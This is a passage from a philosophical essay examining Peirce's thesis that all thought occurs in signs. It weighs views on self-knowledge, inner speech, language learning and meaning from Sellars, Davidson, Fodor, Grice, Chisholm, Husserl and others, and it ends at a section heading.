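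The best argument for his view is that silent words do not show what attitude they express. Krista Lawlor describes a woman, Katherine, who stands by her son's crib and finds herself thinking "have another". The words could express a real wish for a second child or an idle daydream. Katherine imagines holding a newborn baby, notices that this makes her happy, and infers that she wants another child. Annalisa Coliva makes a similar point about the thought "things will look up", which might be a judgement or a hope. Conor McHugh disagrees and says that judging has a feel of its own, which a person can recognise in ordinary cases of knowing her own mind.

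Critics such as Shoemaker and Richard Moran think that Carruthers and Lawlor treat people as strangers to themselves. If the woman had to infer her beliefs, she might believe that the year ends on a Tuesday but reasonably conclude from her behaviour that she did not. She could then say, "It ends on a Tuesday, but I don't believe that it does". Shoemaker argued that no rational person with the concept of belief could be in this position. His critics answer that this sets too high a standard of rationality for ordinary people. The disagreement is mostly about beliefs and intentions, since Carruthers allows that people can recognise purely sensory states without interpreting them.

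Gareth Evans suggested that people ordinarily know their own beliefs by attending to what the beliefs are about, without observing their minds or gathering evidence about themselves. Someone who asks himself whether he thinks there will be a third world war, for example, considers the state of the world. Alex Byrne turned this into a rule for inferring "I believe that p" from "p". Nobody can reason from p without believing p, so anyone who follows the rule forms a true belief about what she believes. The rule resembles Peirce's account of anger, in which attention also goes first to the object.

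The inference looks odd, because the length of a leap year is not evidence of what anyone believes about it. It is also limited, because considering a question may produce a new belief instead of revealing an old one, as Nishi Shah and David Velleman point out. By asking herself how leap years work, the woman can find out what she now thinks about the last day, but not the unexpressed reasoning that first led her to "Tuesday". Psychological experiments also suggest that people often misidentify what influenced their judgements.

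### Learning to speak about thoughts

Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that an "inner process" stands in need of outward criteria. A criterion here is something people go by when they apply a word. Adults teach a child to say "pain" when he has fallen over and is crying, and they could not teach him the word or correct his use of it if pain never showed in anything people did. Likewise, people learn to talk about working something out in their heads from occasions when someone pauses, mutters, counts on her fingers and then gives an answer.

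A person need not consult these criteria in her own case. If the woman says "I think so" when a friend asks whether the year ends on a Tuesday, she is giving a cautious answer about the year. A friend who then asked what evidence she had that she thought so would have misunderstood her. Philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein compare such remarks with a wince or an "ouch". They think Descartes and Peirce both wrongly supposed that she must find out what she thinks before she can say it.

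The comparison is hard to accept in its most extreme form, which holds that "I am in pain" is neither true nor false. The woman could say "I am picturing a calendar" as a lie, and a friend who trusts her can infer that somebody in the room is picturing one. Most present-day defenders accept that these remarks can be true. Dorit Bar-On, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, suggests that the mental state itself can justify the remark that expresses it, without serving as evidence. Critics reply that a response as automatic as a wince is not the kind of achievement that knowledge requires. In any case, "I got there by picturing a calendar" is a claim about past events and how one caused another, so it is not much like a wince, and a sincere speaker may get it wrong.

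Wittgenstein's remark allows for thoughts that nobody expresses. He was describing what words for inner processes need in order to have a use, and many people could still picture calendars without giving any sign of it.

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars tried to show how words with public criteria could come to describe private thoughts. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), he told a story about imaginary ancestors whose language, which he named after Ryle, describes only the public properties of public objects. He then let them add some further abilities:

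1. They learn to talk about what people's utterances mean, and whether the utterances are true.
2. They learn to explain what they observe by supposing things that they do not observe, as physicists explain the pressure of a gas by supposing molecules.
3. A genius named Jones notices that people behave intelligently even when they are silent. He supposes that inner episodes cause this behaviour, and that speech aloud is the last stage of a process that begins with them.
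4. Jones teaches the others to apply his theory to one another, and then to themselves.
5. With training, they learn to report their own inner episodes without first observing their own behaviour.

Jones models the inner episodes on speech, so they have meanings and can be about things. If a hungry man says "Here is an edible object" and eats it, Jones takes the real cause of the eating to be an inner utterance of that sentence. But he adds that no hidden tongue moves and the episodes make no sound. They are also not words people hear in their heads, since Jones does not yet have the idea of a mental image. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* emphasises the result Sellars wanted, that people first suppose that thoughts exist to explain behaviour, and can still come to know their own thoughts directly.

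The story separates how people get the concept of a thought from how they apply it, a distinction Peirce did not make. People may get the concept only by explaining outward facts, yet each of them may be able to apply it to herself without inferring anything from such facts. If so, Peirce was right about where the concept comes from but wrong about how a person uses it. The child he describes, who discovers his own mind because others contradict him, would be learning the concept.

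One weakness of the story is that Jones can train people only when their behaviour reveals what they are thinking. A man may learn to say "I am thinking about food" reliably when he is also glancing at the larder, but this does not prove that he is reliable when his behaviour gives no sign of the thought. His teachers have to assume that the skill carries over, as people do when they trust a thermometer where they have no second instrument to check it against. The assumption is reasonable for thoughts much like those used in the training, but riskier for the intermediate steps of quick calculations, which seldom show in behaviour.

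### Whether only an interpreter can think

Donald Davidson connected thought with speech more closely in *Thought and Talk* (1975; Portuguese translation *Pensamento e Fala*, 2013). He argued that a creature cannot have thoughts unless it is an interpreter of another's speech. He allowed that a speaker may have thoughts she cannot find words for, and thoughts for which no words exist, and he did not think thoughts were silent sentences.

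Davidson began with the difficulty of saying what a silent creature thinks. A man who takes an apple and leaves a pear may prefer what is red, what is on the left, what he saw first or what he believes to be more expensive. A dog may seem to know that its master is home. If its master is the president of a bank, does the dog also know that the president of the bank is home? Davidson thought nobody has any real idea how to decide. He did not think such cases were an argument against thought in animals, because at best they show that the evidence fits many descriptions equally well.

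His main argument has four steps:

1. A creature has beliefs only if it understands that it could be mistaken.
2. To understand this, it must grasp the difference between true and false belief, so it needs the concept of belief.
3. A creature can get the concept of belief only by interpreting speech.
4. So only an interpreter of speech has beliefs.

Davidson held that every other kind of thought depends on beliefs, so the conclusion extends to thought in general. He supported step 3 by describing how an interpreter comes to understand a speaker. A speaker accepts a sentence as true partly because of what she takes it to mean and partly because of what she believes, and the interpreter at first knows neither. The interpreter therefore assumes that she is right about most things and works out her meanings from the circumstances in which she accepts her sentences. To make sense of her when she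 occasionally accepts "It is raining" on a dry day, the interpreter needs the idea that a person can take something false to be true. According to Davidson, people understand the concept of belief only through its role in interpreting language.

Step 1 is the easiest to doubt. Davidson mentions Norman Malcolm's example of a dog that chases a squirrel and barks up the wrong tree. If the dog gives up on that tree and tries the next, it seems to have had a false belief and corrected it, without any idea of what a belief is. A defender of Davidson can say that the dog merely changed its behaviour, but this relies on the requirement in dispute. Montminy objects, in *Triangulation, Objectivity and the Ambiguity Problem*, that Davidson's reasons show at best that a thinker must be able to interact with another creature, and that it need never have done so.

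Even if the argument succeeds, it sets a condition on thinkers, not on each of their thoughts. The woman meets this condition by interpreting other people's speech every day, so she can picture a calendar and never mention it. Davidson also gave speakers considerable authority about themselves. He wrote that an interpretation may be barely tolerable, or not tolerable at all, if it makes a speaker wrong about certain of her own attitudes. But the unexpressed thought may lack a precise content. If everything she says and does fits two descriptions of it equally well, perhaps neither is uniquely correct.

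### What each view implies for an unexpressed thought

The table applies these views to a thought that the woman never put into words or other public signs.

| View | What becomes of the unexpressed thought |
|---|---|
| Peirce | She and others can only infer it from outward facts. If nobody could ever have known of it, there was no such thought. |
| Gertler | She can know directly what the experience is like while it lasts, but not what it causes. |
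| Ryle | She finds out about it from her conduct and her silent monologue. Others have only her conduct. |
| Wittgenstein | She could express it without evidence. The words she would use depend on outward criteria. |
| Sellars | Others infer it. She can report it directly once she has learned the concept and had practice. |
| Davidson | She can have it because she interprets speech, though its content may be indeterminate. A creature that interprets no speech has no thoughts at all. |
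| Carruthers | She infers it from inner speech, images and feelings, as well as from her behaviour. |

Peirce's is the only one of these views that restricts her to outward facts. To defend this restriction, he must explain how she knows about silent words and pictures that nobody could have observed, and his account of imagination does not explain it. Step 1 of his argument therefore looks false as it stands. A more plausible version would be that people know thought both from outward facts and from the words, images and feelings that pass through their minds.

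This change does only limited damage to the wide claim, because Peirce counted inner words, images and feelings as signs. A person who looked inward and found only these would still have found only thought in signs. David Pitt's view is harder to fit with the claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that thoughts have a distinctive feel and that people know what they are thinking by acquaintance with it. If this feel does not come from any accompanying words or pictures, the woman could know directly that she was thinking of Tuesday while no word or image was before her mind. Peirce could still call the thought a sign, but only if it stood for Tuesday to some further thought or action.

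## The objection that thought must come before signs

Many people suppose that they think first and find words afterwards. In his first 1868 paper, Peirce wrote that nobody had a better argument for thought without signs than that "thought must precede every sign". He answered that this argument assumes an infinite series is impossible, and that Achilles does overtake the tortoise.

The Achilles example answers an objection about time: if every sign comes from an earlier thought, and thoughts are signs, the series has no beginning. It doesn't answer two other objections that someone who says thought comes first may have in mind. One is about learning, since a child apparently has to think before she can learn what any word means. The other is about meaning, since ink and noise seem to mean something only when a thinker means something by them.

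### A series with no first thought

The objection about time runs as follows:

1. Before every sign there was a thought that gave rise to it.
2. If all thought is in signs, that thought was also a sign.
3. So there was a thought before it, and another before that, without end.
4. There cannot have been an endless series, because everyone began to think at some time.
5. So some thought is not in signs.

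Peirce rejected step 4. He could not easily reject step 1, because in the 1860s he held that every sign interprets an earlier sign. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on this theory, a first sign would interpret nothing and so would not be a sign.

In the puzzle of Achilles and the tortoise, Achilles runs at ten metres a second, and the tortoise, which has a 100-metre head start, crawls at one. After ten seconds Achilles reaches the place where the tortoise started, but it is now ten metres ahead. He covers those ten metres in one second, and it is then one metre ahead. There are infinitely many such stages, but together they take 10 + 1 + 0.1 + … = 11 1/9 seconds, and then Achilles passes the tortoise. Infinitely many events can fit into a short time if they get shorter quickly enough.

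The race has a first stage and no last one, whereas the thoughts that led the woman to "Tuesday" are supposed to have a last member and no first. Peirce gave an illustration with that second order under Question 7 of the same paper. Someone slowly dips a triangle, point down, into water, and at any moment the surface makes a horizontal line across it. Each line represents a thought of some object, and its length represents how lively the consciousness in that thought is. The point at the bottom has no length and represents the object itself, outside the mind. As the triangle sinks, the line moves up and grows longer, so each thought is livelier than the earlier ones that determine it.

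Before the water's surface makes a line across the triangle at any distance *a* above the point, it makes one at *a*/8, then *a*/4, then *a*/2. If the triangle sinks one centimetre a second and *a* is eight centimetres, these four lines occur one, two, four and eight seconds after the point touches the water. Every line has an earlier one, since a line at no distance from the point would have no length, yet there are no lines before the point touches the water. Peirce concluded that a person can go from having no thought of an object to having one without there being a first thought of it. Likewise, there is no first moment after noon, because there is always another moment between noon and any later one.

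The arithmetic also works for thoughts that take time. Suppose the woman's last thought, that the year ends on a Tuesday, lasts one second, and each earlier thought lasts half as long as the one after it. The whole endless series then takes

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2 seconds.

The last *n* thoughts take 2 − 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ seconds, which is less than two for every *n*, so she need not have been thinking for ever.

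But the early thoughts in this series are very short. The tenth from the end lasts about two milliseconds, and the twentieth about two millionths of a second. If no thought can be shorter than 50 milliseconds, at most 40 thoughts fit into two seconds, and one of them comes first. If each thought must also be half as long as the next, only five fit, because the sixth from the end would last about 31 milliseconds.

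Peirce's reply shows that we can say without contradiction that every thought comes from an earlier one and that thinking began at some time. But it assumes that there is no shortest thought, and he did little to support this. He said that cognition "arises by a process of beginning", like any other change. If thinking is continuous, we can divide it as finely as we like, but we can do the same with a stone's fall. To be a thought, each slice has to stand for something to the next slice. A nerve impulse lasts about a millisecond, so it is hard to see what two millionths of a second of thinking could stand for.

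Peirce had evidence that perceptions which seem immediate have earlier stages. He pointed out that the pitch of a note depends on how fast the vibrations reach the ear, and inferred that people perceive the separate vibrations before they hear a pitch. He also explained how to find the blind spot. The reader puts two coins on a sheet of paper, covers the left eye, looks steadily at the left-hand coin and slides the other towards it. At one place the moving coin vanishes. Since people don't normally notice a hole in what they see, Peirce concluded that the intellect fills it in. Neither case suggests that the earlier stages are endless, and the musical note suggests that they are not, since the vibrations arrive one at a time and one of them arrives first. Peirce would have to say that the impression of that first vibration also built up gradually from nothing.

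He also argued that a thought not derived from an earlier thought would be inexplicable, because a cause outside consciousness can be known only through the thought it is supposed to explain. He held that nobody is entitled to a hypothesis that makes the facts inexplicable. The cause may be knowable only in this way to the person who has the thought, but if a lamp makes her think of a lamp, somebody else can see the lamp and measure the light that reaches her eye.

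Peirce did not need step 1 for the wide claim. Suppose a gardener's thought of a mole is the first in its series, produced directly by the sight of the mound. It can still stand for the mole to her next thought, which is enough to make it a sign. By 1903 Peirce had dropped the requirement that infinitely many signs come before each sign. If thoughts do have a minimum length, the objection about time defeats that requirement but not the wide claim.

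### Learning the first word

Augustine of Hippo raised the difficulty about learning in *De Magistro* (389), a dialogue with his son. His example was *sarabarae*, an unfamiliar word from the Book of Daniel, which he understood as a kind of head covering. A person who hears the word for the first time learns nothing from its sound. Being told that it means a head covering helps only someone who already knows what heads and coverings are. Augustine concluded that people learn what a sign means by knowing the thing, rather than coming to know the thing from the sign.

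In his *Confessions*, Augustine described how he had learned to speak. He watched his elders name an object and move towards it, worked out from their faces and gestures which object they meant, and in time used the same words to express his own wishes. In section 32 of *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein compared the child in this account to a traveller in a strange country who has to guess what the inhabitants are pointing at. He wrote that Augustine describes the child "as if it already had a language, only not this one", and that "think" would then mean something like talking to itself.

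Wittgenstein intended this as a criticism. The traveller can guess that a word names a colour because she already has words for colours, numbers and shapes. If someone points to two nuts and says "two", a person without those words might think "two" is the name of those particular nuts. Augustine therefore explains how someone learns a second language and assumes they already have a first.

Wittgenstein thought that a first language begins with training. He imagined a tribe whose whole language consists of a few builders' orders. A teacher directs a child's attention to a slab by pointing at it and says "slab". Wittgenstein declined to call this a definition, because the child cannot yet ask what anything is called. She learns to act on the word when others use it. Moyal-Sharrock, a philosopher who defends this approach against the view that language is innate, stresses how much of what small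 children hear is accompanied by action. For example, an adult says "up we go" while lifting a child and "down we go" while lowering her.

A child trained to use a word does not have to guess what the teacher means, but must already be able to notice the slab, remember it and treat the next slab as similar. The dispute is about whether these abilities, which come before the first word, count as thought and whether they involve signs.

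Jerry Fodor accepted the picture that Wittgenstein had criticised. He argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that a child really does have a language before she learns to speak:

1. To learn a word is to form and test hypotheses about what it applies to, for instance that "bird" applies to something if and only if it is a feathered animal.
2. A child can test a hypothesis only if she can represent it.
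3. She cannot represent it in the language she is learning, because she does not yet know the word.
4. So she represents it in another language, which she had already.

This seems to start a new regress, since she would need a third language to learn the second. Fodor replied that nobody learns the inner language, because people are born with it. He compared it to a computer's machine code. Programs in other languages must be translated into machine code before the computer can run them, but the circuits respond to machine code directly. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, the inner language is the same for every member of the species and is not equivalent to any spoken language.

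The first step is the weakest, because if Wittgenstein was right about training, a child can learn "slab" without testing any hypothesis. The argument also implies that the inner language can express the meaning of every word a person will ever learn, so a newborn baby already has the means to represent carburettors. Many philosophers find this absurd, but Fodor was willing to accept a great deal of innate equipment and challenged his critics to produce another theory of how people learn concepts.

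Another argument for an inner language, given in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, is that people can in principle have infinitely many thoughts. A finite mind could do this if it built thoughts from reusable parts. The thought that the wave crashed on the beach would then have the same structure as the thought that the wave receded on the beach, and differ in one part. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn added that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.

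The philosopher David Rosenthal (2025), in *Thought, consciousness, and the given*, argues that these regularities may instead come from spoken language, since he sees no serious reason to believe that they hold for creatures without one. He adds that people can often express one thought equally well in sentences with different grammar, so it would be arbitrary to assign one of these structures to the thought. This counts against Fodor's kind of inner language, in which thoughts have the structure of sentences, but not against Peirce, who never required a sign to have parts. A weathercock, for example, is a sign of the wind even though it has no grammar.

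Fodor's theory contradicts the language claim but is a form of the wide claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* defines the inner language as "a symbolic system physically realized in the brain". Fodor's symbols stand for things and affect what the person thinks and does next. His claim is narrower than Peirce's because it mainly concerns beliefs, hopes and other states whose content a sentence could express. The two also use "symbol" differently. For Peirce, a symbol is a sign that works through usage or habit, and Fodor's inner symbols don't work that way. In later work, Fodor held roughly that an inner symbol means *horse* because horses cause it to occur, and that other things cause it only because horses do. Peirce would probably have classed such a symbol as an index.

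A person can agree with Augustine that thought comes before words and still hold that thought is in signs. Augustine himself came close to this position in *On the Trinity*, where he described an inner word that is neither Greek nor Latin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places him at the start of the tradition that William of Ockham made systematic in about 1323 and Fodor revived.

### Where signs get their meaning

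An endless series of signs, each getting its meaning from an earlier one, would not explain where the meaning came from, even if the whole series took only two seconds. In the same way, if everyone in a queue has a coin only because the person behind lent it to them, making the queue endless does not explain where the coins came from. Several philosophers conclude that meaning must start with something other than a sign, and that only thought can be that starting point.

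Paul Grice gave the best-known account of how speakers give meaning to what they utter. In *Meaning* (1957), he contrasted "those spots mean measles" with "those three rings on the bell mean that the bus is full". The spots would mean measles whatever anyone intended, but the meaning of the rings depends on the conductor's intentions. On Grice's analysis, the conductor intends his hearers to believe that the bus is full, to recognise that he intends this, and to believe it partly because of that recognition.

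The last part explains why showing a man a photograph of his wife embracing another man differs from drawing him a picture of it. The photograph will convince him whatever he thinks the informant intended, but the drawing will convince him only if he takes it as an attempt to tell him something. On Grice's view, only the person who makes the drawing means something by it. Grice revised the analysis in 1968 so that the speaker need only intend the hearer to think that the speaker believes what he says.

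A molehill is a sign of a mole in Peirce's sense, just as spots are a sign of measles, even though nobody means anything by it. A gardener has to interpret the molehill, but her thought comes after it. The principle that signs mean something only because thinkers mean something by them is therefore false of signs in general, though it might still be true of words and everything else people use to communicate.

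John Searle defended the principle for language in *Intentionality* (1983). He held that meaning something by an utterance, unlike believing something, cannot stand on its own, and that philosophers should explain language in terms of the mind's intentionality, its power to be about things. He allowed that teachers may find it easier to explain thoughts by comparing them with sentences, but regarded the comparison as only a teaching aid.

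Roderick Chisholm had made a similar case in letters to Wilfrid Sellars, published in 1958. He held that thoughts would be about things even if there were no language, but that nothing would be about anything if thoughts were not about things. He wrote that if there were no people and the mark "Hund" somehow occurred, it would not mean *dog*. Tsuchiya observes in *Meaning and Intentionality* that both men rejected attempts to reduce thought to behaviour.

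Sellars accepted that thoughts come before speech in the sense that they cause it and can occur without it. But he denied that people must understand thoughts before they can understand what speech means. Rosenthal illustrates the distinction with Sellars's remarks about colour. Nobody could have the concept of a red brick without having visual sensations, so sensations come first in the order of being. But people learn to describe sensations by way of the colours of objects, so objects come first in the order of knowing. Likewise, thoughts may produce speech even though people get their concept of a thought from speech, as in Sellars's story about Jones.

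For this to work, Sellars needs an account of what words mean that does not mention thoughts. He proposed that a word's meaning is its role, which consists of its connections with other words and with what people perceive and do. To say that "Hund" means *dog* is to say that "Hund" plays the role in German that "dog" plays in English. Chisholm replied that if the people in the story reflected a little on their statements about meaning, they would see that those statements imply others about the speakers' thoughts. Rosenthal answers that the implication seems obvious to us only because we have thoroughly absorbed Jones's theory. Rosenthal may be right, but a follower of Chisholm can say equally well that the implication seems obvious because it is true.

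Rosenthal has a better argument. If a woman learned what thoughts are by being aware of her own, she would need some reason to regard other people's thoughts as states of the same kind. She knows other people's thoughts by their causes and effects, but she would not learn what causes her own by being aware of them. She might therefore never connect her concept of her own thoughts with her concept of theirs. This problem does not arise if she gets a single concept from explaining speech and applies it to everyone.

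Grice's account is also a problem for Sellars. If people can understand an utterance only by recognising intentions, they need the idea of a mental state before they can understand speech. Rosenthal objects that a liar and an honest speaker want their hearers to believe the same thing, so Grice has to say that they mean the same. Rosenthal thinks the liar means nothing and only pretends to express a thought. This is hard to accept, since people ordinarily say that a liar meant what he said and knew it was false. Solitary speech is a stronger case against Grice, because if the woman mutters "two days left over" when she is alone, she means something by it even though she isn't trying to convince anyone.

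The other doubt, raised by Gauker (2026), is about the roles. Sellars, he argues, neither explains clearly what the moves in language are nor gives any basis for evaluating them. He adds that Sellars modelled thought only on speech that people direct at themselves, and so neglected basic communication between people. If Gauker is right, Sellars has shown where an account of meaning without thoughts would fit, but has not supplied one.

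Chisholm (1984) later developed the opposite view in detail in *The Primacy of the Intentional*. He held that the German word "Pferd" refers to horses because people use it to express thoughts about horses. He refused to speak of an "inner language" or of inner systems of representation, and started instead from three undefined notions: attributing, considering and endeavouring. On his theory, all belief consists of attributing properties to oneself. For example, a man who believes that his neighbour is married attributes to himself the property of living opposite exactly one person, who is married. Chisholm proposed to decide between this approach and its rival by seeing which gives the simpler set of concepts.

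Chisholm's claim that thoughts are about things in their own right is compatible with Peirce's claim that they are signs. The two would conflict if every sign needed someone to mean something by it, because each thought would then need a further thought to make it a sign, and so on without end. But nobody means anything by the molehill, and it is still a sign of the mole. The gardener's thought can likewise stand for the mole to her next thought without her using it to tell anybody anything. Chisholm leaves "attributing" undefined, which keeps his list of concepts short but gives no reason to think that someone can attribute a property without anything in them that stands for it.

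Peirce still has to say what makes the gardener's thought a thought of a mole. In 1868 he answered that later thoughts interpret it. Fodor would appeal to the thought's causes, and Sellars to its role. Defenders of the language claim need an answer more urgently, because they say that thoughts consist of words. If English words get their meaning from the thoughts of English speakers, those thoughts cannot get their meaning from English words. The defenders must show that public usage gives words their meaning without relying on thoughts that speakers already have.

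### Telling oneself what one thinks

In the first of his *Logical Investigations* (1900–1901), Edmund Husserl argued that people have no need to inform themselves of their own thoughts. When someone speaks to another person, her words express a meaning and also indicate to the hearer what is going on in her mind. Husserl thought that this second function disappears when she is alone. A man may say to himself, "You have gone wrong, you can't go on like that", but according to Husserl he only imagines himself speaking. He tells himself nothing, and indicating his thoughts would be pointless, because he experiences them at the moment he has them.

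Husserl held that words keep their meaning in solitary thinking, even if the thinker only imagines them. Such words are still signs in Peirce's wide sense. But Husserl denied that people learn of their own thoughts from signs, and this contradicts the evidence claim.

Jacques Derrida attacked the argument in *Voice and Phenomenon* (1967). He pointed out that a word is a word only because people can repeat it. The woman's silent "Tuesday" and her spoken "Tuesday" are both instances of something repeatable, so Derrida doubted that anyone could separate really telling oneself something from merely imagining doing so. He also questioned Husserl's phrase about the very moment. In his later work on time, Husserl described the present as including a hold on what has just passed, as a listener hearing a melody still has the previous note in mind. If so, nobody has a complete thought in an instant,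 and there is always some gap between thinking and knowing what one thought.

The point about time agrees with Peirce, who wrote that there is no thought in the immediate present. But a gap between moments need not be filled by a sign. Husserl denied that retention of the previous note is an image or a sign of it, and Derrida needed a further argument to refute him. The point about repetition is sound, but it applies only to people who are already using words.

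People do sometimes tell themselves things. The woman may write "366 = 52 weeks + 2" so that she does not forget it while she works out the next step, and a man may repeat a telephone number under his breath until he can dial it. They use these signs to keep a thought available for later, and Husserl's argument does not rule out that use. The examples also show that Peirce did not have to claim that a sign to oneself conveys new information.

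### Which claims the objection damages

The difficulty about learning is most serious for the claim that all thought is in language. If that claim is true, a child has no thoughts until she has learned some words, so she cannot learn her first words by working out what adults mean. A defender of the claim has to explain those first words entirely by training, and must also deny that infants think, which is an empirical question. To answer the argument about the source of meaning, the defender must also explain what words mean without appealing to thoughts outside language.

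The objection is much weaker against the wide claim. An unlearned inner code would be a system of signs, and a thought can be a sign without anyone meaning anything by it. To count against the wide claim, it would have to produce a thought that stands for its object but is not interpreted by anything further, and no form of the objection does.

The evidence claim does not depend on whether thoughts or words came first. Husserl's argument does bear on it, but that argument depends on his premise that people are directly aware of their thoughts as they have them, which Peirce denied.

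## The reply that every thought is interpreted by another

If a thought is a sign, something has to interpret it. Peirce's second paper of 1868, *Some Consequences of Four Incapacities*, says that the thinker's own later thoughts interpret it, whether or not anyone else learns of it. The repaired argument about outward facts needs this premise.

### Three relations of a thought

Peirce held that a thought has the same three relations as any other sign. It is a sign to some later thought that interprets it, it stands for some object, and it stands for that object in some respect. Suppose a man is walking home along an unlit lane and has these thoughts:

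1. There is a light on the hill.
2. It is moving.
3. It is a cyclist.

His second thought interprets the first, because it adds something about the light he has just noticed. His third interprets the second in the same way. Peirce wrote that a thought "addresses" the next one. He added that it may also reach another person through speech, perhaps only after much inner development, but the man on the lane does not have to say anything.

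All three thoughts have the same object, the thing on the hill. According to Peirce, a thought refers to an outward thing only by way of an earlier thought of that thing. In the second thought, "it" refers to whatever the man had just thought of as a light, and in the third, to whatever he had just thought of as a moving light. This explains how he can correct himself. If he next realises that the thing is a car with a broken headlamp, he is still thinking about the same object, because his new thought is that what he took for a cyclist is a car.

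The second thought stands for the object only as something that moves, leaving out its colour and brightness. Peirce first wrote that the respect in which a thought stands for its object is the thought itself, then qualified this by saying it is at least what the later thought takes the earlier one to have been. This qualification makes a thought's content depend partly on the thought that follows it.

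Peirce thought that attention connects one thought with the next. He observed that the more attention people pay to a thought, the longer they remember it and the more closely their later thoughts follow from it. If the man had barely noticed the light, he might have had no further thought about it.

A sudden noise might also distract a thinker before a later thought has interpreted his current one. Peirce replied that people have "a hundred things" in mind at any moment that receive very little attention, and that a train of thought fades gradually when something else displaces it. While it fades, each thought is interpreted or repeated by a later one, so the train has no last member, much as the series in his Achilles reply had no first. He inferred that the fading is gradual from his view that a new experience always takes time to arrive, so nothing would stop the old train at an instant.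 The inference is weak because a gradual cause can have a sudden effect, as when a slowly increasing load snaps a rope. Peirce allowed that death may be an exception, ending all thought abruptly.

### Why a thought has no meaning at an instant

Peirce objected to the common view that a concept gets its meaning from the other concepts it contains, as the concept of a cyclist contains that of a bicycle. He argued that thoughts are events, and one event cannot literally contain another that happens at a different time. The thought of a cyclist might contain something similar to the thought of a bicycle, but nobody can hold a past thought beside a present one to compare them, so their similarity is always a hypothesis. Peirce concluded that when people call one concept part of another, they mean that they normally judge the two to be connected in this way, and that judgement is a further thought.

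When a person has a thought, only its feel is present at that instant. They cannot even think "this is present to me", because the feeling has passed before they can reflect on it. Peirce concluded that a thought's meaning lies in what later thoughts may connect it with, so the meaning is "altogether something virtual".

One step in this argument is doubtful. Peirce claimed that two thoughts cannot be similar unless a mind brings them together, because thoughts exist only as someone regards them. But two footprints can be alike even if nobody has compared them. The conclusion does not need this step, because a similarity between two momentary feelings would not make either of them about anything.

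One could object that if no thought has a meaning at any instant, no thought ever has one. Peirce replied that this is like arguing that a body never moves because it has no room to move in any of the spaces it successively fills.

Suppose someone drops a stone from a tower. Ignoring air resistance, it falls 4.9*t*² metres in *t* seconds, so after one second it has fallen 4.9 metres. The stone covers no distance at that instant. In the tenth of a second after it, the stone falls 1.029 metres, an average of 10.29 metres a second. In the first hundredth of a second after it, the average is 9.849 metres a second. As the interval shrinks, the average approaches 9.8 metres a second, which physicists call the stone's speed at that instant. The stone has this speed because of where it is at other instants. Someone who knew only its position after one second could not tell whether it was falling,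 rising or resting on a ledge.

The comparison answers the objection by showing that a series can have a property that nothing at a single instant would have alone. But a stone's speed at an instant depends only on its positions just before or after it, whereas Peirce let the meaning of a thought depend on thoughts that may come much later.

Motion also requires only different positions at different times, and we can understand position without understanding motion. But a series of different feelings is not enough for meaning, since a toothache can be followed by an itch without either being about anything. Peirce would say that the later feeling must represent the earlier one, but representation is what he was trying to explain. The comparison therefore shows that meaning could belong to a series of thoughts, but not how it arises there.

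### What a record of one moment would leave out

Suppose a perfect record of what the woman with the leap year was conscious of at one instant contained a picture of a grid with seven columns. If Peirce was right, this record would not settle what the picture meant. If she goes on to look along the bottom row for the last day of 2024, the picture stood for that year. If she uses the columns to count off seven days at a time, it stood for weeks in general. If it only reminds her of a dentist's appointment, it contributed nothing to her answer. An investigator who wants to know how she reached "Tuesday" therefore needs to know what she did with the picture.

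One could object that a record of her whole brain at that instant might be enough to predict her next thoughts, much as we can predict a stone's fall from its position, its momentum and the forces on it. Peirce could accept this, because he wrote that "a real effective force behind consciousness" connects thoughts, and a complete record might capture that force. The investigator would still learn what the picture meant only by working out what it would lead her to think or do.

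Later thoughts can also be wrong about earlier ones. A week later, the woman may sincerely but wrongly tell a friend that she did the division and pictured nothing. If any later thought could settle what an earlier one was, nobody could misremember. At the end of the 1868 paper, Peirce wrote that the existence of a thought now "depends on what is to be hereafter", specifically on the community's future thought. He meant what the community would conclude with complete information, so the woman's mistaken report would not settle the matter.

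Peirce later distinguished three interpretants of a sign, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains as follows:

- The immediate interpretant is the general understanding that a sign is fit to produce, apart from its context.
- The dynamic interpretant is the effect that the sign actually produces on someone's mind.
- The final interpretant is the interpretation that people would settle on if they considered the matter far enough.

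For example, someone says, "I saw her duck under the table", and a listener thinks of a pet bird. His dynamic interpretant is mistaken, and he can correct it by asking whether "duck" was a noun or a verb. Hookway (2011), in *The Pragmatic Maxim and the Proof of Pragmatism (3)*, suggests that only the dynamic interpretant, of the three interpretants, can contain error. This distinction lets Peirce hold that later thoughts help to fix what an earlier one meant, without holding that whichever thought comes next does so.

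### Chains that never end

In 1868 Peirce required every sign to have an interpretant and every interpretant to be a sign, so a chain of signs can never end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows what would happen if one did. If the man on the lane drops dead as he thinks "It is a cyclist", nothing interprets this thought, so it is not a sign. An interpretant has to be a sign, so the thought before it has no interpretant and is not a sign either. The same is true of every earlier thought in the chain. Peirce's exception for death would therefore deprive all these thoughts of meaning, including those the man had while he was well.

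To avoid this result, Peirce could require only that a sign be able to produce an interpretant. As Hookway reports, Peirce wrote in 1909 that a sign must have "its peculiar Interpretability before it gets any interpreter". On this view, the man's last thought is a sign because it would have led him to step on to the verge. Peirce had already moved toward this view in the 1868 paper, where he located a thought's meaning in what later thoughts *may* connect it with.

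An endless chain would still be a problem if each thought got all its meaning from the next. Someone who knows no Finnish and has only a dictionary written in Finnish can look up word after word without learning what any of them means, and a longer dictionary would not help her. If each thought already meant something and led to another, the chain could go on forever without this problem.

The Peirce scholar T. L. Short argued in *Peirce's Theory of Signs* (2007) that the early theory fails in two ways. It holds that each thought refers to its object through an earlier thought, so it cannot explain what connects any of them with the object. It also holds that each thought depends on a later one for its significance, so it cannot explain why any of them is significant. Cheryl Misak, in a review of the book, agrees that Short has shown that the doctrine of 1868 was "deeply flawed" and that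 Peirce had corrected the flaws by 1907.

### Connecting thoughts with things

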